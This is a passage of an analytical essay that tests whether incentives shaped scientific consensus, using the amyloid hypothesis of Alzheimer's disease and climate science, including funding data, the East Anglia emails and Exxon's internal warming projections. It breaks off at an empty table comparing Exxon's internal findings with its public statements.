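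3. Did scientists agree before the money arrived? A reward can't have caused an agreement that is older than itself, though it can keep one alive for too long.
4. Do estimates move with the reward? If bias produces the findings, they should change when the reward grows, shrinks or reverses. The Bundesbank's lower estimates of what bond purchases did for output are weak evidence of this kind.
5. Did predictions made in advance come true? The outcome doesn't depend on who paid for the forecast. But the prediction must be one that would probably have failed if the position were false.
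6. Do hostile auditors reach the same result? An auditor who would gain from finding an error, and who has the full data, is in the position of the specialists whose rewards oppose the claim.

No single answer is decisive, but each should change an outsider's estimate of how easily the specialists could have agreed on something false. These questions also apply to the finding that humans are warming the planet, but a medical case in which the critics may be largely right is a better first test.

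### The amyloid hypothesis

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described "plaques and tangles" in the brain of a middle-aged woman, according to Beckstrom's *Alzheimer's research* (2019). The plaques consist mainly of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid, and the tangles of a protein called tau. Supporters of the *amyloid hypothesis* hold that amyloid build-up sets off the disease, so removing it should slow the patient's decline. The hypothesis always had respected critics, so it was probably never a consensus in the strict sense, but most drug developers relied on it for decades.

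Several of those critics say their criticism cost them grants. Rachael Neve, who co-led the 1987 discovery of a gene involved in making amyloid, wanted to study how nerve cells die. She says an NIH official told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her funding. Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found a herpes virus in the brains of Alzheimer's patients in 1991, and nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper. In 2004 she applied for a fellowship meant for unorthodox ideas. One reviewer rated her outstanding, but two were dismissive, one calling her subject "a fringe topic". The neuroscientist George Perry says a friend on a grant panel told him that his criticism of amyloid had sunk his application.

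The science writer Sharon Begley collected such complaints in a 2019 investigation for the news site STAT, which The Free Press has since revisited. Begley reported that influential researchers believed in one theory so dogmatically that they thwarted the alternatives, and several scientists called them a "cabal". Zaven Khachaturian, a former director of Alzheimer's research at the National Institute on Aging, told Beckstrom that the amyloid idea had become "an infallible belief system".

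This is a charge of *groupthink*, in which members of a group stop questioning what they all believe. It could be true even if every amyloid researcher is sincere. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading proponent of the amyloid hypothesis, does not think anyone deliberately tried to block other approaches. He has also said that broader research would have put the field further ahead, but he blames low NIH funding for the neglect of other ideas.

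The dissenters' stories are specific and resemble each other, which makes them hard to dismiss. But NIH rejects most applications, and anyone with an unpopular idea can attribute a rejection to the idea. A proper test would compare how amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of similar quality fared. Interviews with disappointed applicants can't replace that comparison. Selkoe's concession is probably better evidence, because it goes against his own interest.

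### The doctored paper

The charge of fraud concerns different conduct, the possible faking of images in a 2006 *Nature* paper from the University of Minnesota. The paper linked memory loss to a form of amyloid called Aβ*56. Its lead author, Sylvain Lesné, collected the data and images, and Karen Ashe was its senior author, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. About fifteen years later, researchers who look for faked images noticed problems with crucial images in the paper. One of them, the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag, avoided the word "fraud" and spoke of "red flags". Proving misconduct would have required the original, unpublished images, according to Medical Brief.

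Ashe later acknowledged that the paper contained doctored images and said she had known nothing about them, according to *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images*, a news story from June 2024. By then the paper had nearly 2,500 citations. *Nature* retracted it on 24 June, as Olson reported in *University of Minnesota retracts pioneering studies in stem cells, Alzheimer's disease* (2024). Lesné was the only one of the seven authors who did not agree to the retraction. Researchers who tried to reproduce the work doubted whether Aβ*56 could be detected as the paper described.

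The journalist Charles Piller, who investigated the case, makes a much broader accusation in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, an excerpt from the book *Doctored*. The book describes suspicions about papers by several dozen Alzheimer's researchers, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal to retract Alzheimer's study after investigation finds misconduct* (2025). That number is worrying, but the papers vary in importance. The study facing retraction in the Retraction Watch article had only 32 citations.

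Scientists disagree about how much the 2006 paper mattered. Undark's *The Rise of the Science Sleuths* (2024) reports that some thought a landmark finding in support of the amyloid hypothesis had become unreliable, while others insisted that nobody had ever used the paper as proof. The dates favour the second group, because the main genetic discoveries came more than a decade earlier and companies had already tested anti-amyloid treatments in patients before 2006. Without the paper, the field would have lacked a popular candidate for the most harmful kind of amyloid but would still have had most of its other reasons for suspecting amyloid.

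Fraud and groupthink also need different evidence. Original image files could settle what happened in Lesné's laboratory, but not why Neve's funding was at risk. Grant panels could have been closed-minded even if every image in the field were genuine. The two problems may have made each other worse, since reviewers probably check a result less carefully when they expected it. But a geneticist writing on Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers, attributes the recent exposures partly to new image-recognition software, so tolerance of welcome results can't be the only reason the doctored images escaped notice. The geneticist, whom Piller's book names as one of the "cabal", rejects that label.

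### How the amyloid hypothesis does on the tests

If the dissenters' accounts are accurate, academics had an incentive to favour amyloid. Raymond Tesi, an executive trying to raise money for a different approach, estimated that 90% of spending on Alzheimer's research and drugs in 2015 was based on the idea of reducing amyloid. Companies' incentive to favour amyloid is less clear, because they profit from any drug that works. Biogen, which developed the amyloid antibody aducanumab, is now testing a drug against tau.

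Scientists worked out the composition of amyloid in 1984, and from 1987 they linked it to mutations in families whose members develop Alzheimer's before the age of 65. The big investments in drugs came later, so drug money can't have produced the genetic evidence. Geneticists also search for whatever differs between patients and other people without having to assume a cause, so a favourite theory has less room to influence them.

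But these inherited cases are only about 5% of the total. APM Reports (2019) traces the assumption that ordinary dementia in old age is the same disease to a handful of neurologists and leaders of the new National Institute on Aging in the 1970s. They told Congress that with enough money they would soon find a cure. A common disease justifies a larger budget than a rare one, so there was already a funding incentive when this assumption took hold. The assumption may still be correct, but early agreement on it is weaker evidence than agreement on the genetics.

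Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, a review published in April 2026, pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The drugs' manufacturers funded all 17, so outsiders can't compare funders. Yet 15 of the trials tested drugs that failed or that companies withdrew, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Whatever sponsors did for antidepressants, they did not make most of these drugs look successful.

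Aducanumab is the best example of an estimate moving towards the result that would be rewarded. Biogen stopped its trials in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail, then reanalysed a larger set of the data and applied for approval. Ten of the eleven outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted against it. The agency approved the drug anyway in 2021, on the ground that it removed amyloid plaque, and three advisers resigned. By accepting plaque removal as a stand-in for benefit to patients, the agency gave companies a reward that depended on the amyloid hypothesis being true. Nothing suggests that anybody altered the data, but the agency required less evidence for approval.

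Hostile critics of the amyloid hypothesis accept part of it. Neve made one of the founding genetic discoveries, and Perry, who has criticized the hypothesis for many years, agrees that the genetics pointed to a critical role for amyloid. Itzhaki thinks amyloid is involved, but as a consequence of what she sees as the real cause. They disagree with the field about whether amyloid drives the common form of Alzheimer's and whether removing it helps.

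The hypothesis does worst on its main prediction, that clearing amyloid would slow the disease. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that after 18 months the antibodies had a trivial effect on memory, thinking and the severity of dementia, and at best a small one on everyday functioning. About 119 in 1,000 patients on the drugs developed brain swelling, compared with 12 in 1,000 on a placebo. The reviewers advised researchers to try other mechanisms. Italian public bodies helped fund the review, and Italy's public health service would have to pay for such drugs, so these funders arguably had an interest in a negative answer.

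Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the pooling. If two drugs slowed decline by 30% and fifteen did nothing, the average over equally large trials would be a slowing of less than 4%, which matches none of the drugs. The World Dementia Council adds that many older trials enrolled people without checking that they had amyloid in their brains. Alzforum's *Is It Time to Approve Drugs Based on Amyloid Removal?* reports that some researchers think the trials of two newer antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, have settled the debate, because the drugs that removed a lot of amyloid did affect the disease.

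These are fair objections to the average, but the benefit is small even for the newer drugs. In its main trial, lecanemab reduced decline over 18 months by 27%, or 0.45 points on an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that its effect may last for five years, though the placebo comparison ran for only 18 months. So amyloid probably contributes to the disease, but clearing it has mostly failed to stop or greatly slow the disease in people who already have symptoms. Companies that badly wanted a success spent some three decades and billions of dollars on these drugs, so the small benefit is itself a reason to doubt the stronger claim.

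It doesn't follow that the dissenters' treatments would have worked. Guth (2026) counted 567 Alzheimer's trials and found uniformly negative results, both for drugs aimed at amyloid and for those aimed at tau, inflammation, metabolism and the connections between nerve cells. Guth blames institutional and financial pressures for preserving poor definitions of the disease and poor timing of treatment, which would have harmed every approach.

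A more promising result for tau came in November 2026. Volpe, in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (2026), reported that patients on the best-performing dose of Biogen's diranersen declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who had started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. This is an interim result from a mid-stage trial, and promising Alzheimer's drugs have often failed in larger ones. Even if larger trials confirm the result, the amyloid hypothesis could still be right, since many of its supporters think amyloid sets off the damage done by tau.

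Supporters now predict that antibodies will work much better if patients receive them before symptoms begin. A trial of this idea, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, was still under way in September, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). If this early treatment also fails, supporters can no longer blame the earlier failures on starting too late.

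## The argument that incentives drive climate science

Critics of the amyloid hypothesis could point to trials in which patients did not improve. Climate scientists cannot run a controlled trial on the planet, so a mistake might survive for longer. Several critics of climate science think a mistake has survived, and that money and careers explain why. Their texts make a better case than the popular jibe that climate scientists are "in it for the money", though most also contain accusations that have little to do with incentives.

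### Fear as a source of funds

Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the fullest version of the argument in *Climate Science* (Lindzen, 2008), a conference paper he revised in 2012. He begins with why governments fund science. Radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb left the American government grateful to scientists after the Second World War, and for some twenty years it funded basic research in the hope of more such advances. Lindzen thinks that by the end of the 1960s scientists had come to believe that their funding really depended on fear, whether of the Soviet Union or of cancer.

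Scientists who are supported out of gratitude have a reason to solve problems, but those supported out of fear lose that support when the problem goes away. The end of the Cold War removed one major fear, and Lindzen lists the environment among the fears that replaced it.

Lindzen also argues that universities press for more and larger government grants because the overheads pay the administrators they hired to deal with grant rules. He thinks this favours computer simulation and big programmes without a definite goal over theory, which is difficult and cheap. In his view, climate science was especially exposed because it was a small, immature field, people easily associate its subject with natural disasters, and environmentalists had made it the focus of their efforts. He says the system may not be corrupt in itself but is easy to corrupt.

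The argument about fear explains why a whole field might want its problem to stay open, but individual scientists make the choices. Suppose 1,000 scientists share a research budget of $1 billion, and one of them finds proof that the danger is minor, which would halve the budget. On average each scientist, including her, would lose $500,000 of research money, but she alone would get the credit for one of the most famous discoveries of the century. Her incentive to keep the problem open is weak, provided that someone will fund and publish her work. Lindzen also concedes that progress sometimes slows because a problem is hard or because the existing answer is correct.

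People who run research programmes are in a different position, because their success does depend on the size of the budget. Curry (2015), in *Is federal funding biasing climate research*, distinguishes their incentives from those of researchers. For a researcher at a large state university, she writes, success "pretty much equates to research dollars", which bring laboratory space, a high salary and promotion, though she thinks the recognition of colleagues matters more at the most prestigious universities. A programme manager succeeds by enlarging the programme and having some high-profile results to announce, and an agency succeeds by protecting its budget. All three do better if they fit in with current political priorities. Managers write the calls for proposals and choose among the applicants, so they could create a selection effect without influencing any scientist's judgement.

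Curry was discussing a paper written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in which David Wojick and Pat Michaels listed 15 kinds of bias that federal money might cause. They describe a cascade in which Congress pays for a slanted programme, the agency issues several slanted calls for proposals, each call produces several projects, and each project produces several papers and press releases. They say that they are making no specific allegations and that somebody needs to find out whether such a cascade has happened.

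### Careers and "manufactured consensus"

Judith Curry, the climatologist among Energy Secretary Wright's five authors, supported the IPCC's conclusions until leaked emails between climate researchers appeared in 2009. She told the US House of Representatives in *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (Curry, 2017) that she had fallen victim to groupthink. She accepts that the planet has warmed for at least a century, but argues that climate scientists turned the hypothesis that humans are the main cause into a "ruling theory" too early, because governments wanted a consensus to base a treaty on.

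Her testimony describes how a scientific consensus could be distorted without anyone lying. Scientists have reputations and funding at stake and, like everyone else, find fallacies more easily in arguments for conclusions they reject. Normally their different biases cancel out. But if journals, professional societies and funding agencies all lean the same way, a field can go astray for decades.

She also borrows an argument from the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly. As more specialists accept a claim, their acceptance makes up more and more of the evidence for it, until it outweighs the original measurements. A scientist who studies lake sediments may believe that humans caused the warming largely because the IPCC concluded so. That scientist's agreement then adds almost nothing to the IPCC's reading of the evidence, just as the followers of Goldman's guru add almost nothing to the guru's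 opinion. The argument does not apply to specialists in attribution, who study how much of the warming is due to human activity.

Curry resigned a tenured post at the Georgia Institute of Technology in January 2017. Explaining her decision, Curry (2017) wrote that climate scientists get funding, publications, prestigious jobs and professional recognition only if their work goes in approved directions. She no longer knew what to tell young researchers, who she said often faced a choice of "scientific integrity versus career suicide". She had advised several young sceptics, so she has better grounds than most people for saying that they are afraid. Her account does not show how often that fear has altered a published result, and her own career is mixed evidence for her claim. She left with 186 journal articles, and had published papers on the uncertainties of climate science after she began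 to dissent. She says she stopped partly because she found the process boring.

### Whose motives people examine

In *Incentives, Ideology, and Climate Change*, the economist Peter Klein (2015) objects to a double standard in a *New York Times* article, which attributed opposition to climate science to conservative ideology and fossil-fuel money but did not discuss what might motivate the mainstream. Klein points out that climate research receives billions of dollars, and that many supporters of the consensus already favoured more government control of markets. He says he is not calling anyone a fanatic or a "money-grubber", but argues that if private interests matter on one side of a debate, they also matter on the other.

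Klein is right that the same rule should apply to both sides, but the rule has to consider what each funder wants as well as how much it spends. An oil company loses money if people believe its product is dangerous, whereas an agency that launches satellites can continue its work regardless of what they measure.

Some government funders do have a stake in the findings. Curry quotes a letter from Christopher Monckton, a British opponent of climate policy, about a commentary that predicted health benefits from carbon standards proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By Monckton's count, four of its authors had taken part in projects with EPA grants worth about $46 million, yet the authors declared no competing financial interests. Curry contrasts this with the sceptical researcher Willie Soon, who was publicly condemned for not disclosing $1.2 million he received over a decade.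 The EPA grants paid for research projects and were not personal income, but an agency that wants to introduce a rule benefits from findings that support it. Of the critics' examples, this is the closest to a drug company testing its own drug, though it concerns the benefits of a regulation, not the cause of the warming.

### Where the critics allege deliberate conduct

Klein writes only about incentives and ideology, but Lindzen also describes what he calls "Conscious Efforts to Politicize Climate Science". He says small executive councils speak for scientific organisations with thousands of members, so a few activists can control an organisation's statements. In his account, activists with two council seats may be able to block statements they dislike, and later get one they want by cooperating on other business. He also says that for more than 20 years a special nominating group at the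 National Academy of Sciences admitted environmental activists without the usual vetting, and that these activists could then veto other candidates.

If that is true, it is bad faith whether or not anybody was paid. Most of Lindzen's evidence consists of affiliations. For example, John Firor, an administrator at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, chaired the board of Environmental Defense from 1975 to 1980. But someone already convinced by the evidence that warming was dangerous might well join an environmental group, so a list of memberships cannot show whether the conviction or the membership came first. Lindzen's point about councils is still a reason not to treat a professional society's statement as the considered view of every member, although councils do not write the research papers.

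Lindzen gives both kinds of explanation when he discusses data. He writes that "Data that challenges the hypothesis are simply changed" and that the situation suggests "overt dishonesty", but then allows that many scientists may sincerely think their job is to vindicate the theory. His best argument does not require dishonesty. Climate records are full of errors, and if researchers look only for the errors whose correction would bring the data closer to the models, the record as a whole can become slanted even if every correction is legitimate. He thinks this happened with estimates of tropical temperatures in the last ice age, though he accepts that the corrections themselves were probably sound. The wheat researcher who checked only the high-yielding uncoated plots for weighing errors made the same mistake.

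Curry's testimony shifts in a similar way. She describes groupthink and self-deception, but also scientists "playing power politics with their expertise" and trying to silence people who disagree. In an interview that the television journalist John Stossel recounts in *The Fake Climate Consensus* (2023), she went further, saying that some United Nations officials took up climate change out of hostility to capitalism and oil companies. The claims that officials have hidden motives, that scientists fear for their careers and that scientists share blind spots are separate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

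### Where the money goes

Critics usually start from the size of the climate budget. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, reports in *Climate Change* (2018) that federal climate funding rose from $3.6 billion in 1993 to a proposed $12.9 billion in 2017, adjusted for inflation. Only a minority of this money is for climate research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Climate Change Funding from FY2008 to FY2014*, 68% of the $11.6 billion the president requested for 2014 was for developing and deploying energy technology, and 23%, or about $2.7 billion, was for science. Technology to reduce emissions also received $3.5 billion of the $4.4 billion increase in annual funding between 2010 and 2017.

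Engineers who work on batteries or nuclear reactors may gain if the public worries about climate change, but they do not produce the evidence that humans cause warming. Research funding is the relevant figure for climate scientists' incentives. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) lists what federal agencies reported spending on research into global environmental change, in millions of 2023 dollars.

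| Fiscal year | NASA | National Science Foundation | Other agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 763 | 86 | 179 | 1,028 |
| 2000 | 1,589 | 255 | 447 | 2,291 |
| 2010 | 1,350 | 384 | 934 | 2,668 |
| 2020 | 1,597 | 267 | 813 | 2,677 |
| 2021 | 1,727 | 709 | 1,217 | 3,653 |
| 2023 | 1,774 | 836 | 1,637 | 4,247 |

The critics are right that research money grew quickly in the 1990s, when it more than doubled. But it was almost the same in 2020 as in 2010, so if climate scientists raised alarm during that decade to get more research money, they did not succeed.

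The jump in 2021 is harder to interpret because agencies decide what to count. The National Science Foundation's figure rose from $267 million to $709 million in one year, so part of the jump may come from relabelling existing work. Relabelling would support Curry's view that agencies align themselves with political priorities, though it would not change any scientific result. The totals also understate the cost of climate research because they leave out observing systems such as satellites.

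Klein thinks climate funding would nearly disappear if policymakers stopped believing that emissions cause warming, which is probably too strong. GAO examined 533 programmes at six agencies that reported climate funding and found that only 18, with about 6% of the money, had climate change as their main purpose. The others had additional purposes, so many would presumably survive. But these figures include technology as well as research, so climate research itself could still lose a great deal.

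*Climate scientists would make more money in other careers*, from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, addresses how much grant money scientists personally receive. It quotes Scott Mandia's breakdown of a NASA grant application for $437,232 over three years.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Support for the 135 teachers taking part | $152,679 |
| Overheads | $76,064 |
| Consultants | $4,000 |
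| Pay for six investigators | $204,490 |

The lead investigator would have received $49,175 of the pay, or about $16,400 a year. This is only one example, and it is unusual because the money was for teaching schoolteachers about climate data, not for research. The same page gives salaries from about 2011 at Pennsylvania State University, where the average tenured geosciences professor earned around $120,000 a year and a new recruit a little under $70,000.

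These salaries are comfortable but not lavish, and they show that scientists don't pocket their grants. But Curry's argument is about promotion, laboratories and standing, which salary figures don't address. Even if a scientist would take home only $16,400 a year from a grant, she may lose her job if she never wins one.

### Certainty or uncertainty

In an April 2006 *Wall Street Journal* column, Lindzen described a "triangle of alarmism" in which people with an interest in alarm exaggerate ambiguous scientific statements, the exaggeration raises the political stakes, and politicians then pay for more research. He asked who "puts money into science" where nothing is alarming. A reader posted the full column on RealClimate (2006), a blog run by climate scientists.

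The scientists who run RealClimate answered that continued uncertainty, not alarm, brings in money. Daniel Kirk-Davidoff of the University of Maryland, who had once written a paper with Lindzen, developed the point (Kirk-Davidoff 2006, in *Lindzen*). He argued that climate scientists might have had a reason to exaggerate the problem 25 years earlier, when few people had heard of it. Once the public accepted that the problem was real, anyone who wanted research money would have had reason to stress how much remained unknown. Instead, the most worried scientists were saying that the basics were clear and asking for money for fuel efficiency and carbon storage, which would go to other people. The researchers with a reason to play up uncertainty were the curious ones, who wanted to study clouds and could claim that this would help predict warming.

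Grist, an environmental magazine, published a similar reply. It argued that two scientists who pretended together that the climate was poorly understood might each gain 20% more funding, whereas one who proved the other's work worthless might double her own. The figures are invented, and the argument holds only if grant panels reward people who expose errors, which critics deny. It also answers a charge of conspiracy, and neither Klein's complaint nor Lindzen's account of fear requires one.

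Some RealClimate readers were unconvinced. One, Mike Carney, quoted a *Science* article by James Hansen, the NASA scientist who had warned Congress about warming in the 1980s. The article reported that the planet was out of energy balance and also called for more satellite measurements. Carney wrote that raising the importance of a problem does not reduce the need to study it.

Carney had a point, because research funding plausibly depends on both how serious a problem looks and how much of it remains unknown. Suppose funding is proportional to seriousness, rated from 0 to 10, times the unknown share. A problem rated 10 scores 0 if scientists understand it completely and 5 if they half understand it, while a problem rated 1 scores 1 if nobody understands it. A scientist who wants funding therefore does best to say that the danger is serious and the details are unclear.

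Kirk-Davidoff's reply counters the claim that scientists overstate their certainty to win grants, but not the claim that they overstate the danger. Still, honest scientists would also say "serious, with details unclear" if that were true, so we can't infer scientists' motives from that message alone.

The budget figures support his other observation. The 2014 request included about three times as much for energy technology as for science, and energy technology also received most of the later growth. If climate researchers were lobbying for their own benefit, they were not very effective.

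### Attention and prestige

Critics have a stronger argument about attention than about grants. Journals, newspapers and universities all give scientists attention, and a frightening result may get more of it than a reassuring one. According to a Cato Institute commentary, prominent journals favour papers that make big news, so more horrifying results are more likely to bring promotion, citations and further grants. In this account, governments then summarise the accumulated papers to support a policy. Curry similarly wants universities to hire and promote people for the rigour of their work rather than for "flash" papers in *Nature* and *Science*.

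Her own experience is an example. She co-wrote a 2005 paper, which found that the share of hurricanes in the two strongest categories had doubled. Environmental groups flew her to meet politicians and, she told Stossel, treated her "like a rock star". Other researchers then pointed out gaps in the hurricane records, and she concluded that bad data and natural variability explained part of the increase. She became famous before the correction, a delay that Heesen's model of scientific careers describes. The climate scientist Patrick Brown later said that he had shaped a *Nature* paper on wildfires to suit what he thought the journal wanted.

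The Cato commentary relies on Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of competing laboratories, but the simulation supports less than the commentary claims. Careless laboratories in the simulation produce more false results, both alarming and reassuring. A slant towards alarm would also require editors to prefer alarming results, which is plausible but needs evidence. The commentary also says that the more money a government puts into a small field, the worse the science becomes. In the simulation, however, the damage comes from competition to publish, which more money for the same number of scientists might well reduce.

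The incentive to seek attention should also vary by topic. A paper linking a recent flood or hurricane to warming is more likely to make news than the hundredth paper confirming that humans are warming the planet. A sound paper showing that humans are not warming the planet would be major news, though. Rewards for attention are therefore more likely to cause errors in research on extreme weather and damage than in research on what is causing the warming.

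### What the argument predicts

Wojick (2016) tried to test the argument in *Measuring bias in the U.S. federally-funded climate research* by analysing the language of federal budget documents. He found that they barely mention natural variability as a possible cause of warming, and calls this "paradigm protection". But the budgets would barely mention it whether the consensus was true or false. Officials who plan cancer research presumably say little about the possibility that smoking is harmless. A useful test needs evidence that would differ depending on whether the consensus was true.

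| What to look at | If rewards for alarm produce the findings | If the evidence produces them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to climate records | Nearly all bring the data closer to the models | Some go each way |
| Past forecasts | The planet warms less than scientists forecast | Errors fall on both sides |
| Research paid for by oil companies or sceptics | It finds a smaller human influence | It finds about the same |
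| Dates | Agreement follows the money of the 1990s | The main findings are older |
| Changes of government | Findings soften when officials are hostile | Findings do not follow elections |

Except for the one about corrections, these predictions adapt the general tests of an incentive explanation to the climate critics' claims. Changes of government can test that explanation because American governments have not always wanted the same answer. Kirk-Davidoff had heard of officials telling scientists to hold back findings of high climate sensitivity (the warming caused by a given rise in carbon dioxide) until after an election. He offered this only as an anecdote, as Lindzen did with his stories of dissenters who lost their grants.

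Forecasts could also be too low. Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and Dale Jamieson wrote an essay titled "Scientists have been underestimating the rate of climate change", and in a book on scientific assessments, written with others, they blame the pursuit of consensus. Curry (2019), in *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus*, noted that the book, which she had not yet read, made a case against consensus-seeking, as she had for years. Curry and the book's writers object to the same practice but expect it to cause opposite errors. If the planet has warmed faster than the IPCC forecast, that would count against Lindzen's theory of alarm, but Curry's objection to forced agreement could still hold.

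None of these observations would show whether anyone acted deliberately. If activists and scientists consciously politicised the field, as Lindzen alleges, they would probably have admitted doubts or aims to each other that they hid from the public.

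## What private records show about good and bad faith in the climate dispute

Whether somebody has been dishonest depends on what they believed at the time. Papers and speeches show what a person wanted others to believe, but private letters, memos and emails are often the only evidence of what the person thought. A conflict between the two is about the best evidence of dishonesty an outsider can get.

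When people's private records match their public statements, that is weaker evidence of honesty than a mismatch is of bad faith, because people also pretend in front of their colleagues. It also matters who chose the records. Someone who steals 100,000 emails, of which one in a hundred looks bad out of context, can publish 1,000 that all look bad. Even complete records show only what people believed, not whether they were right.

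Three sets of records from the climate dispute allow this comparison: one from mainstream scientists, one from an oil company, and one from a group of sceptics working for the US government.

### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody published about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in Britain. The unit compiles a record of land temperatures and estimates past temperatures from tree rings. The university commissioned two inquiries, one into the unit's science and one into its scientists' conduct. The second, *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), is more useful for judging honesty.

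In the most famous email, from November 1999, the unit's Phil Jones told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" of adding thermometer readings to each series, in one case from 1961 onwards "to hide the decline". "Mike" was the American climate scientist Michael Mann, who had published in the journal *Nature*. The decline was in the temperatures estimated from one set of tree rings, though many people assumed it was in global temperature.

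Researchers compare tree rings with thermometer readings from the same years, then use the rings to estimate temperatures in earlier centuries. In one series, which Jones's colleague Keith Briffa compiled from wood density, the estimates fell after 1960 while thermometers showed warming. Researchers call this mismatch *divergence* and do not fully understand it. When Jones prepared a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, he cut Briffa's series off at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings.

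Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic who had been asking for the unit's data, called this "the deletion of inconvenient data after 1960". Jones told the inquiry that by "trick" he meant a good way of doing something, and that he had wanted to show the most likely course of temperature and the faulty estimates were no use for that. Russell and colleagues accepted that researchers may cut a series short or join two kinds of data, but found the graph misleading because neither the caption nor the text explained what Jones had done. According to The Independent, panel member Geoffrey Boulton said there had been no intention to mislead.

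The omission mattered because if these trees missed the warming after 1960, they might also have missed warm periods in the Middle Ages, and readers could not have suspected this from the graph. In Jones's favour, scientists discussed divergence openly in journals, including in the unit's own papers, so he was not hiding it from specialists. But he did slant a graph meant for the public. Whether he was dishonest depends on whether he wanted readers to think that the trees agreed with the thermometers or only wanted a tidy graph, and the email is consistent with either.

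Critics also made the far more serious charge that the unit had tampered with the thermometer record. To check this, Russell and colleagues downloaded weather station data from public archives and calculated the temperature trend themselves. The trend was much the same whichever stations they chose, with or without adjustments to the data. They concluded that the unit could not have reached a predetermined answer without help from scientists in several independent organisations.

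A dispute over Chinese weather stations reflects less well on Jones. He had used their records in a 1990 paper on whether the growth of cities exaggerates warming. A related paper by Wei-Chyung Wang said the stations had moved rarely, if at all, and in 2007 a critic, Douglas Keenan, alleged that Wang had made this up. Jones advised the journal to reject Keenan's article before he had checked the criticism. Wang's university investigated and found no misconduct. Jones then reanalysed the data and reported in 2008 that the stations' exact locations made no difference to the original conclusion. He later admitted to *Nature* that the stations "probably did move".

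Russell and colleagues were most critical of how the unit handled data requests. Jones once asked a critic why he should share his data "when your aim is to try and find something wrong with it", although outside checks are useful because they look for errors. In February 2005 he wrote that if two of his critics learned of Britain's new Freedom of Information Act, he might "delete the file rather than send to anyone". In 2008 he asked Mann to delete emails about an IPCC report, and later wrote that he had deleted "loads of emails" himself. The inquiry found clear incitement to delete emails, but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information already requested.

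The unit did face some harassment. In five days in July 2009 it received about 60 requests, evidently part of a campaign, since one applicant had forgotten to replace the words "insert 5 or so countries" in the template. But the first person to make a formal request, in 2007, had asked only for a list of the stations behind the temperature record. The university directed him to two enormous archives, promised him the list only after he appealed, and took another six months to send it. Russell and colleagues think such responses helped provoke the campaign.

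This is defensiveness, and deleting emails to keep them from future applicants looks like bad faith towards the public. The unit's scientists were much more honest when they wrote to each other about the climate. In 2003 Briffa told colleagues that he did not belong to Mann's camp and that the comparison between medieval and recent warmth still needed much better evidence, but that he favoured the view that recent warmth was "likely unprecedented". Four years later the IPCC said roughly the same in public, describing the late twentieth century as "likely" the warmest 50-year period in at least 1,300 years.

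While drafting the IPCC's chapter on past climates in 2006, Briffa warned a colleague, "Let us not try to over egg the pudding". He also urged the colleague not to let Mann or one of the IPCC's leaders push the authors "beyond where we know is right". Both sides of the dispute can cite these remarks, which suggest that Briffa expected pressure to overstate the case and resisted it. He also secretly sent reviewers' comments to Eugene Wahl because he feared he was "not as objective as perhaps I should be". Wahl was an odd choice to check Briffa's objectivity, since he had written a paper defending Mann's work. Still, asking a colleague whether he was being fair suggests that Briffa was not knowingly deceiving the public.

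Contempt probably damaged the unit's judgement more than deceit did. Its members called critics or their work "prat", "rubbish" and "crap", and Russell and colleagues thought this hostility may have blinded some of them to valid points. Dependence on grants could also have affected their judgement, since most of the staff had long relied on short-term funding. De Freitas, an editor whom the unit's scientists had attacked for publishing a sceptical paper, raised the issue of funding in 2003, though he was defending his own conduct.

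In *Climategate Inquiries*, published by the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group sceptical of climate policy, Montford complained that the inquiries were hurried and too close to the people under investigation. He has a point, since the university paid for an investigation of its own staff and Russell's team was largely unable to search the server that held the unit's other emails. These weaknesses leave some doubt about the scientists' motives, but not about the temperature trend, which anyone can recalculate. The inquiry on conduct did not judge whether the unit's science was right, so the reliability of the tree rings was left for other researchers to assess.

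### Exxon's scientists and Exxon's advertisements

In 2015 journalists uncovered documents showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its executives about global warming since 1977. Some of the documents contained numerical forecasts, which *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared with the warming that followed.

"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and had copied the other four from outside research. The paper counted a projection as accurate if the difference between its trend and the observed one was within the margin of error. This standard slightly favors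 vague forecasts, because a wider margin allows a larger difference.

Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Some documents gave separate projections for high, middle and low emissions. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. When they adjusted for the difference between the emissions the scientists had assumed and actual emissions, 75% passed with either way of counting. On average the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period.

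The company's public statements were very different. In the table, "ppm" means parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air.

| Subject | What company scientists reported | What the company or its chief executive said in public |
|---|---|---|
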